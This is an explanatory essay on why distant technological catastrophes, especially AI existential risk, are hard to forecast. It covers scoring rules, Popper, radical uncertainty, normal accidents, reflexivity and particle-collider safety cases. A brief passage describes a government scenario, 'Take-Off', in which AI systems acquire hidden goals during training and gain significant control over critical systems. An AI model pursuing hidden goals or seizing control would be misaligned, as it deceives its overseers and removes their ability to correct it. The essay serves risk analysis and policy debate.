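# The Limits of Forecasting Distant Technological Catastrophes

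## What forecasting a technological catastrophe involves

Forecasting a technological catastrophe means estimating whether a technology will cause harm on an enormous scale, and by when. Researchers have made such estimates for risks including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and particle physics experiments. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now the most debated case. The worst outcome discussed is an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Because nobody has observed one, people who estimate its likelihood borrow methods from forecasters of nearer and more familiar events, such as rain, car accidents and elections.

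### Forecasts, scenarios and foresight

A forecast is a statement about a future event that somebody can later check, usually with a probability and a date. "AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040" is a good example, because the prize covers a short published list of famous mathematical problems and mathematicians can tell whether a proof is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and the researchers checked, cites a 2025 survey on this forecast. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter gave it only 30%.

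A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, presented as possible but not necessarily likely. "Take-Off" is one of five in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In it, the leading AI systems outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, while the United States and China race each other and neglect safety. The AI systems have acquired hidden goals during training and have significant control over critical systems. *AI Scenarios 2030* gives "Take-Off" no probability and places estimates of likelihood outside its scope.

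Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures in order to prepare for them, without claiming to know which will happen. The OECD's *Strategic foresight* defines it in much the same way. A ministry with a plan for retraining workers could test it against all five British scenarios without deciding which one is coming. In "Slow Burn", only certain roles and sectors lose jobs to AI, and a small scheme might be enough. In "Transformation Economy", AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers by 2030, and the same scheme would be far too small.

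The three also differ in what would count against them. If the Millennium question resolves yes, that counts against the experts who gave it a 30% chance. "Take-Off" would not be mistaken if its events never happened, because it never predicted that they would.

### Where the probabilities come from

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking up how often similar drivers have crashed. The similar drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who crashed is the base rate. The insurer could use everyone in the city as the class, or only people of the same age with the same kind of car, and no choice is clearly correct. The choice hardly matters for car insurance. The critics' essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on the data, which an insurer can tolerate.

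Base rates are harder to choose for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring forecasters' accuracy, pointed out that one could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, as a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or as a forced currency conversion. Each of these classes has its own base rate, and the forecaster has to choose among them by judgement. The critics hold that no class is close enough to extinction by AI to use at all.

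A forecaster without a usable base rate can still give a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, contrast this with the frequentist view, on which a probability reflects how often something occurs over many repetitions. The forecaster starts from a prior belief and revises it by Bayes' theorem, which determines how much new evidence should change it. The forecaster should still give reasons for the number so that other people can challenge it.

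With plenty of evidence, a forecaster's starting estimate, or prior, soon stops mattering. Beard and colleagues warn that there is little evidence about existential risk, so the prior largely determines the final estimate. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 30%, and both then see evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' theorem moves the first to about 2% and the second to about 46%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the evidence has not brought them closer to agreement.

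A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about 20% of the events given a 20% chance should happen. Calibration can be judged only over a whole record, not from a single forecast. It is also easy to be calibrated without being useful. Where it rains one day in five, someone who gives a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell which days will be wet.

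### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known. Write *p* for the probability the forecaster gave, and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 if the event happened and *y* = 0 if it did not. The two usual rules are:

- Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic score = −ln(the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened)

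Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% probability and it happens, the Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). The logarithmic score is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.04 and about 0.22.

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces this property to the problem Brier set out to solve in 1950. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when the forecaster reports *q*. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% and says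 so can expect a score of 0.16. Reporting 10% raises the expected score to 0.17, and reporting 0% raises it to 0.20.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score treat forecasts of rare events differently. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives an example in which the true chance of an earthquake is 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who says "zero" gets a better expected Brier score than anyone who says more than 2 in 1,000. Under the logarithmic score, the same forecaster receives an infinite penalty if the earthquake occurs, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the forecast probability approaches zero. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding how bad it is to rule out an event that then occurs.

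One score is also weak evidence about a forecaster. Events with a true probability of 20% happen one time in five, and when one does, a forecaster who said 20% scores 0.64 even though the forecast was exactly right. Waghmare and Ziegel's remedy is to average competing forecasters' scores over many cases and prefer the forecaster with the lower average.

### Rain, an election and an extinction

That remedy suits some subjects much better than others.

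| | Rain tomorrow | A national election next year | Extinction by a technology that does not yet exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases | Thousands of days | A few dozen elections at best | None |
| Feedback | Within a day | Within about a year | Perhaps decades away, with nobody left to score a "yes" |
| Stable process | The physics stays the same | Voters, parties and polling methods drift | The technology changes under the forecaster, and people react to the forecast |
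| Clear definition | Millimetres in a gauge | An official count | Clear for "everyone dies", disputed for most of the steps before it |

Weather forecasters have every support in the table. They can also compare their forecasts with the base rate, which they call climatology. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) gives the usual formula, a skill score equal to 1 minus the forecaster's average Brier score divided by that of climatology. Where it rains on 20% of days, climatology has an average Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who averages 0.08 there has a skill score of 0.5, and one who does no better than always forecasting a 20% chance of rain has a skill score of zero.

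An election forecaster has less evidence to work with. Americans have held about two dozen presidential elections since modern polling began in the 1930s, and a year before the vote nobody knows what the economy will do or, sometimes, who the candidates will be. But each forecast can be checked against the result, and after a few elections it will be clear if a forecaster always leans towards the incumbent.

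Forecasting human extinction lacks almost all the supports available in other fields. Weather forecasting, for example, has national agencies, rival research groups and decades of correction behind it. Carl Sagan remarked, in a line Beard and colleagues quote, that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Many forecasters practise on nearer questions, but Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long and vague ones. They also note that nobody had a track record of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, because it had not arrived when they wrote.

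Unlike rain, technological development can also respond to forecasts about it. Moore's Law began as Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in chips, but Sarma and colleagues describe how companies turned it into a shared plan and worked to keep up that pace. A prediction that powerful AI is close can likewise attract money and talent, or the attention of regulators.

Definitions are a duller problem, but they probably cause more trouble. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, and more than 1,300 forecasters put the probability at 96%. To make the question checkable, the site had narrowed it to performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts the 96% but dismisses its importance, arguing that exam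 results are a poor guide even to whether AI will replace workers.

### The questions inside "how likely is an AI catastrophe?"

Someone who puts the chance of a technological catastrophe at 10% has answered at least five questions: whether a dangerous capability will arrive, when, how widely people will use it, what harm will follow, and how people will respond.

It helps to estimate the chance that a technology arrives separately from the chance that it causes disaster if it does. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century, and a 50% chance that it kills everyone if it does. Another is certain that it will arrive and puts the chance of disaster after that at 10%. Both therefore put the overall risk at 10%. If a laboratory then builds such an AI, the first person's estimate rises to 50%, while the second person's stays at 10%.

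People often confuse when a capability first exists with when it spreads. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in ordinary products and from its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so past delays may be a poor guide. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap reflects the difference between a thing being possible and people doing it, and some comes from how the questions were worded.

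The same level of capability can lead to different amounts of harm. The Government Office for Science rates each of its scenarios from 1 to 5 on several scales. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, but "Slow Burn" scores 4 for security and "Open Frontier" only 2, because attackers in "Open Frontier" generally outpace defenders. Harm can also come before wide use, since a single system inside a laboratory could be dangerous before the public has heard of it.

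When forecasting a catastrophe, people most often leave out how humans will respond. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep working to reduce a risk about as hard as they did when somebody assessed it. They suspect that this overstates future danger because it leaves out new safeguards, though they allow that economic development may make global systems more fragile. A forecaster who says "10%" may mean the chance after everyone has reacted or the chance if nobody does, and these can be very different numbers. If a warning leads people to prevent a catastrophe, it will also look like a false alarm afterwards.

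### Risk and what lies beyond it

In safety work, risk usually means probability multiplied by loss. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation explains why small probabilities get so much attention. But any error in the estimated reduction changes the result in proportion, so if the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, the expected number of lives saved is about eight thousand.

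Economists distinguish risk from uncertainty in a way that goes back to Frank Knight in 1921. For Knight, risk covers situations where people can measure the probabilities, as at a roulette table or in a large insurance pool. Knightian uncertainty covers situations where people cannot measure them, even if they can list what might happen. Under deep uncertainty, which is worse still, people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The Government Office for Science extends the term to cases where even the range of possibilities is unknown, and argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities will not resolve them.

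Not everyone accepts these boundaries. On the subjective view, a person can assign a probability to any event, however strange, and the useful question is how much evidence supports it. Someone could assign 50% both to heads on a coin tossed ten thousand times and to a war between two countries that do not yet exist, but only the first estimate has enough evidence behind it to withstand a challenge.

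### The two sides

People in the AI industry call a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction "p(doom)". Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts his at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says the figure isn't precise and reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and wants a pause in AI development now. People who warn of catastrophe argue that, with everyone's life at stake, even a modest probability is enough to justify acting, and that waiting for proof could mean waiting until the catastrophe happens.

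Critics reply that these probabilities seem more authoritative than they are. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) criticises a post by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk objects that such a figure sounds scientific, as if its author knew something other people do not. Shendruk then restates the deadline as 2030, which cuts the decade to about four years and makes it a different forecast. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a fuller case. It argues that the estimates are guesses because there are no comparable past cases and no tested theory, and that a government should give people a better justification than a guess when it restricts their freedom. The essay favours policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, and it does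 not object to forecasting AI milestones. Other sceptics accept that the technology may come soon but doubt that it will change the economy quickly.

The critics reasonably argue that people who want to stop others from building something should be the first to give reasons. But that rule does not make the probability low, and the critics' essay also predicts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That prediction needs a kind of evidence that the other side lacks. Irving has a similar difficulty, since a list of unresolved disputes does not lead to 50% any more obviously than to 5%. On joining the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, Gowers admitted to not knowing how worried to be, which may be the most common position. Which side is right is therefore a later question than whether either has the means to judge, and that depends on what each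 forecasting method can establish about an event like this one and where it fails.

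## Arguments that some outcomes cannot be foreseen

Some philosophers, economists and sociologists argue that certain events cannot be foreseen, even with the kind of additional data and better models that improved weather forecasting. Their arguments differ in what they rule out. People might still be able to estimate a catastrophe's probability without knowing its date, or to see what kind of accident to expect without knowing how it will start. Any such limit also applies to reassuring forecasts that no catastrophe will happen.

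### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *The Poverty of Historicism*, set out to refute historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. Marxism was his main example. The core of the argument has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
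3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Popper defended it on the grounds that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because then they would have discovered it today. In an example from the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, someone in 1957 with a clear idea of how the internet would work would have made the internet part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this was not a logical proof, and he separately developed one to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a computer could not output today the result of a year of calculation unless it had already done that calculation.

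Popper held that scientific predictions normally have the form "if X happens, Y will happen", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Astronomers can drop the "if" and predict eclipses centuries ahead only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, so they know that the conditions will hold. Human society has none of these properties, so Popper did not think its future could be predicted in the same way.

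One objection is that Popper makes his conclusion true by definition. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason given is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition of future knowledge doesn't show that there will be any. The objection is logically correct but makes little practical difference. The article accepts that discoveries have constantly surprised people and probably will continue to, so the second step still holds as a well-supported generalisation.

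A more damaging objection is that people can often predict a discovery without knowing its content. Some people at the start of the twentieth century expected television without knowing how to build it. The experts who gave probabilities for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem did not need to know the proof. Popper's self-prediction argument also doesn't rule out one person predicting what another will discover. An engineer who has seen a company's unreleased model knows something about what the public will learn next year.

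In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg (2021) argued that the critique "overshoots its goal" and looked for long-range claims that evidence could still refute. Physical limits provide the easiest examples. Unless current physics is badly wrong, a data centre in 2060 will need electricity and will not send signals faster than light, whatever anyone invents in the meantime.

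Trends are a less secure basis for forecasts than physical limits, but they are more informative about AI. Sarma and colleagues count growth in computing power as a real predictive signal because it follows from the economics of hardware. They also count scaling laws, the fairly regular improvement in AI models as developers train them with more computing power and data. They cite a 2025 finding that the length of research-like tasks AI systems could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Six more doublings at that rate would take three and a half years and turn a one-hour task into a 64-hour one. A forecaster could make this projection without knowing which technical ideas would produce the improvement.

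Popper accepted that trends exist but objected that people mistake them for laws, when a trend can stop or reverse if the conditions behind it change. The growth in computing power, for example, depends on companies continuing to spend and chipmakers continuing to improve their chips. A forecast based on that growth should therefore be conditional on investment and technical returns continuing, and Popper allowed conditional forecasts of this kind. He also limited his own conclusion, writing that he had refuted the possibility of predicting events only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them.

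The future of AI depends heavily on discoveries nobody has made yet, including the designs that would make a far more capable system and the methods that would make it safe. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts that give a firm date, or a detailed mechanism that relies on an idea nobody has had. It does not rule out conditional forecasts. Nor does it rule out subjective probabilities, because someone who says "30%" doesn't claim to have derived the future from a scientific law.

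The argument applies equally to confident reassurance. "Researchers will learn to control these systems in time" and "present methods will never get there" are both predictions about future knowledge. The argument matters for a decision only if that decision needs the kind of prediction that Popper excluded. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this reply in a debate over longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. As Masrani recounts in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Daniel pointed out that astronomers and climate scientists already make some long-run predictions, so the dispute is about which ones longtermists need.

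### Outcomes missing from the list

A forecaster who gives up on predicting discoveries can still assign probabilities to what might happen. Those probabilities have to add up to 100% across all possible outcomes, but any list of outcomes for a new technology is probably incomplete, unlike the list for a roll of dice.

In *Radical Uncertainty*, the economists Kay and King (2020) define the title phrase as uncertainty that nobody can resolve by looking something up or using a known probability distribution. "We often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen," they write. They distinguish this from rare events with calculable probabilities, such as a long losing streak at roulette. For them, radical uncertainty includes events nobody can imagine, but most of it lies between those and calculable risks, where people can speculate about what is coming but have no agreed way to settle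 their disagreements.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply the idea to AI by comparing it with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they only need to estimate how often the drug will cause it. The paper argues that people cannot even list all the harms that advanced AI might cause. It sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. An attack with a nerve agent that AI helped to design belongs to the imagined group. The paper proposes moving events out of the unimagined group by writing detailed scenarios and having insurers price them.

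People tend to forget that the last group exists. Carpenter and colleagues borrow the term "Lucretius problem" from the writer Nassim Taleb for the habit of assuming that the worst harm on record is the worst that can occur. The habit is at least as old as Aristotle, who thought that people had already found out almost everything, many times over. Urbanomic's *Future Trajectories* points out that, on that view, people must already have met every danger too. Human extinction cannot appear in anybody's records, so people who learn only from records will overlook it.

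If a forecaster leaves out a possible outcome and the probabilities of the rest add up to 100%, those probabilities are too high overall. For example, a forecaster might list three outcomes for a new technology and miss a fourth that has a probability of 20%. Even if the proportions among the three are right, each of their probabilities will be 1.25 times what it should be.

| Outcome | Forecaster's probability | Probability with the missing outcome included |
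|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | 70% | 56% |
| Disaster through deliberate misuse | 20% | 16% |
| Disaster through accident | 10% | 8% |
| The outcome nobody listed | 0% | 20% |

Each of the original three figures is too high by a quarter, although their ratios to one another are correct. The overall risk of disaster is also wrong, and whether it is too high or too low depends on the missing outcome. If that outcome is another disaster, the total risk is 44%, not 30%. If it is harmless, such as a safety technique that makes the technology useless as a weapon, the total is 24%. The error also may not be spread evenly across the three figures. A forecaster who had treated "no serious harm" as everything other than misuse and accident would have to take all 20 points from that category.

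Experiments suggest that people fail to notice such gaps. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of work first published in 1978, showed people diagrams that sorted the reasons a car might not start into four to eight branches, including a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". When the researchers left causes out, people should have given "all other problems" a much higher probability, but they largely failed to. Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake as students. People also gave a cause more weight when the researchers split it into two branches. This should worry people who warn of catastrophe, since a long, finely divided list of AI dangers may look more probable than the same dangers under two headings.

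An obvious repair is to add a line for "something else". The list is then complete on paper, but the new line needs a number. The economist Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how a person could choose one consistently. The person cannot assign a probability to a particular thing that nobody has thought of, but can still assign one to the event "the next thing will be new". One family of rules gives

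probability that the next case is of a new kind = (*αK* + *θ*) / (*T* + *θ*)

where *T* is the number of cases so far and *K* is the number of different kinds among them. The person chooses *θ*, which reflects how strongly they expected novelty at the start, and *α*, which sets how far past surprises raise the expectation of more.

If a technology has had ten accidents of four different kinds, the chance that the eleventh is of a new kind is 1/11, or about 9%, when *α* = 0 and *θ* = 1. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed this rule in 1838. Raising *α* to 0.5 makes the chance 3/11, or about 27%. This threefold difference comes from the choice of *α*, which the accident record does not determine.

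Schipper connects the method to existential risk using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might destroy civilisation. The method helps least with that kind of catastrophe. With no past cases, the formula gives a probability of 1, which means only that the first case will be the first of its kind. The formula doesn't measure how harmful a new kind will be. The method also assumes a process that stays roughly the same from one draw to the next, but AI developers keep changing what they build.

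In an essay also called *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay argues for doing without numerical probabilities. He and King had written before COVID-19 that people must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. But he maintains that asking for the probability of an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 makes no sense. Many economists think a rational person must have such probabilities, because someone without a consistent set could be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Kay answers that sensible people refuse most bets and say "I don't know".

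That goes too far, because someone who expects two such pandemics a century can put the chance of one starting in any given month at about 1 in 600 and then divide it among the likely places. The result would be rough but not meaningless. A government deciding whether to ban a technology also has to act as if the risk were above or below some level. Kay is more convincing when he says that many guesses at the same quantity do not add up to a probability distribution, because a thousand people working from the same incomplete list will all leave out the same thing.

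Outcomes missing from a forecast therefore undermine any claim to know the total risk, but they do less to undermine claims about particular mechanisms or rough comparisons between them. They usually weaken reassurances more than warnings, because someone who warns of disaster needs only one credible route to it, while someone who says the total risk is tiny must have considered every route, including those nobody has described. The warner loses this advantage if the forecast has missed a safeguard that would block the one route the warning depends on.

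### Accidents from combinations of small failures

In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will fail in ways their designers did not foresee, even when the designers understand every component. He reached this view by studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The stuck valve and the misleading light were ordinary faults, but together they hid the problem from the operators.

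Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system. A system has high interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unfamiliar or invisible ways. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly causes changes in others, leaving no slack for anyone to intervene. Perrow's example of a tightly coupled system with low complexity is a dam, where one failure spreads but the parts interact simply enough for engineers to see how. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when a teacher falls ill, somebody finds a substitute. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators face combinations of failures they have never seen and have little time to understand them.

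The number of possible combinations of failures grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million groups of three. Nearly all are harmless, but engineers cannot test them all to find the few that are dangerous. Extra safety equipment adds parts and therefore more combinations. Perrow notes that a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

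Management cannot easily solve the problem either. In his introduction to risk research for forecasters, Nathaniel Cooke describes Perrow's advice to let operators on the spot make decisions in complex systems and to centralise control in tightly coupled ones. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled therefore needs local and central control at once. Perrow thought people should abandon such systems, a view other scholars consider fatalistic.

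Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged this pessimism by studying organisations that rarely fail. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on fieldwork in American air traffic control, on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company with its own nuclear plant. All three ran hazardous, complex, tightly coupled technology, yet were far more reliable than organisation theory predicted. The researchers call them high-reliability organisations. According to Cooke, they tend to defer to whoever has the relevant expertise, look actively for problems and keep learning.

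The strength of this reply depends on how people in these organisations became good at their work. Air traffic controllers guide planes every day, and carrier crews repeatedly launch and land aircraft, so both can learn from many small errors. Nobody can practise in this way for an accident that would destroy the organisation or everyone outside it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also argue that findings about these organisations have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

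Perrow's theory is also hard to test. A 2000 review of *Normal Accidents* in MIT Technology Review said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which all came after the first edition, confirmed the theory perfectly. But people who look for unexpected interactions after an accident will usually find some. A fair test would also count the complex, tightly coupled systems that have not failed. Those cases are hard to interpret, since a plant that has run safely for forty years fits both theories: its staff may be very good, or its accident may not have happened yet.

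Perrow's word "normal" adds to the difficulty because it means that accidents are inherent in such a system, not that they are frequent. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year will almost certainly have one over a long enough period, but the chance of one within 50 years is only about 5%.

Perrow's argument therefore gives no date or probability, and it implies that people should not expect a full description of the mechanism beforehand. It can still help identify which systems are most prone to surprises. It does not support a developer's claim that a product is safe because engineers have checked every known way it could fail. It also offers little support for predictions of extinction. At Three Mile Island, the core melted but the containment building held. Even with good reason to expect surprising accidents with AI, a separate argument is needed to expect one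 that kills everybody.

### When people act on the forecast

Another difficulty is that a forecast about people can change what they do, which social scientists call reflexivity. Officials who believe a warning about a dangerous technology may pay for safeguards, which makes the harm less likely. But a rival company or government may read the same warning as news that a powerful technology is within reach and speed up its work, which makes the harm more likely or brings it closer.

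The best-documented case of a forecast influencing its own outcome is Moore's Law, which was a forecast of progress rather than a warning. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues), because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. The forecast held for a long time, but its success cannot show how well Moore understood the technology, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it.

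A warning that prompts action can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30% and another at 1%. Governments believe the first forecaster, act, and cut the chance to 3%. No catastrophe happens. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the first forecaster gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.0001. The second looks far more accurate, even though the first may have been right about the risk without the warning.

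The first forecaster could have made two forecasts, 30% if governments did nothing and 3% if they acted. That would be fairer, and Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions like these because decision-makers need to know how their choices change the odds. But if governments act, only the 3% forecast can be scored, even though the 30% forecast justified the action. Testing the 30% forecast would require many similar cases in which some governments acted and others didn't, and those don't exist for a global catastrophe.

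Accurate forecasts are possible in principle despite reflexivity, the effect of a forecast on the outcome it predicts. Suppose the chance of disaster would be 40% without a warning, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough safety work to cut the risk by one point. A forecast of 40% would reduce the risk to zero and be wrong, but a forecast of 20% would reduce it to 20% and be right. To find that figure, the forecaster has to know how people will respond, and for AI nobody does. Some would regulate it and others would race to build it, and the proportions could change within a year.

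Reflexivity undermines forecasts that give a single unconditional probability or date, and it makes their track record harder to interpret. It has little bearing on whether a proposed mechanism is sound. Reassuring forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. If people believe a technology is safe, they may drop the precautions that kept it safe, and a forecast of slow progress may slow progress by putting off investors. A sceptic who keeps correctly predicting "no disaster" may be a good judge of the technology, or may have been right only because other people ignored the predictions and took precautions.

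## Why small catastrophe probabilities are hard to check

Physicists who assess the danger of a particle collider work from well-tested theories, and their forecasts don't affect how protons collide. But when they put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, nobody can run the collider a billion times to check. At such small probabilities, the chance that the physicists have made a mistake may matter more than the number they calculated.

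### When the safety argument may be flawed

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument. The catastrophe could happen with the argument sound or with it flawed, so the full probability is the sum of the two cases:

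P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

Here P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*, and it is the only one of these terms that the report supplies. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The two parts of the sum are then:

- Sound argument: 0.999 × one in a billion, or about one in a billion
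- Flawed argument: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the physicists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. But physics may have a lower error rate than medicine, and a safety report on a famous machine gets far more checking than an ordinary paper.

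Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%, but it does matter for very confident claims in either direction. Suppose one person concludes from an argument that extinction by AI is 99% likely, and another concludes from a different argument that the chance is one in a million. Both accept a 20% chance that their own argument is flawed and a 10% risk of extinction if it is. The first person's overall estimate falls to about 81%, while the second person's rises to about 2%, or 20,000 times the original figure.

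### Particle colliders and a bomb test

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. From this they calculated that the risk was below two in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the calculation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the physicists' upper limit on the risk.

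The collider's safety case had a flaw. It relied on the survival of the Earth and the visible stars, but people can only find themselves in a place that has survived, however high the risk. Experts missed this error until Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Correcting the error did not reveal a danger, since their new estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

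Concern about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, centred on microscopic black holes. A 2008 safety analysis gave three reasons not to worry. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each reason covers a case in which the previous one fails, and Ord and colleagues praise this design.

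They still thought the analysis left too much unexamined. If society would accept a risk equal to 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of the LHC destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had justified a figure that low. The LHC has since run for years without harm. That rules out a large annual risk, but those years would almost certainly have passed without harm even if the annual risk were one in a million.

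*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although one mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number. Even if the argument had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

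Experts have also made errors that caused harm. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory but left out of their model the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

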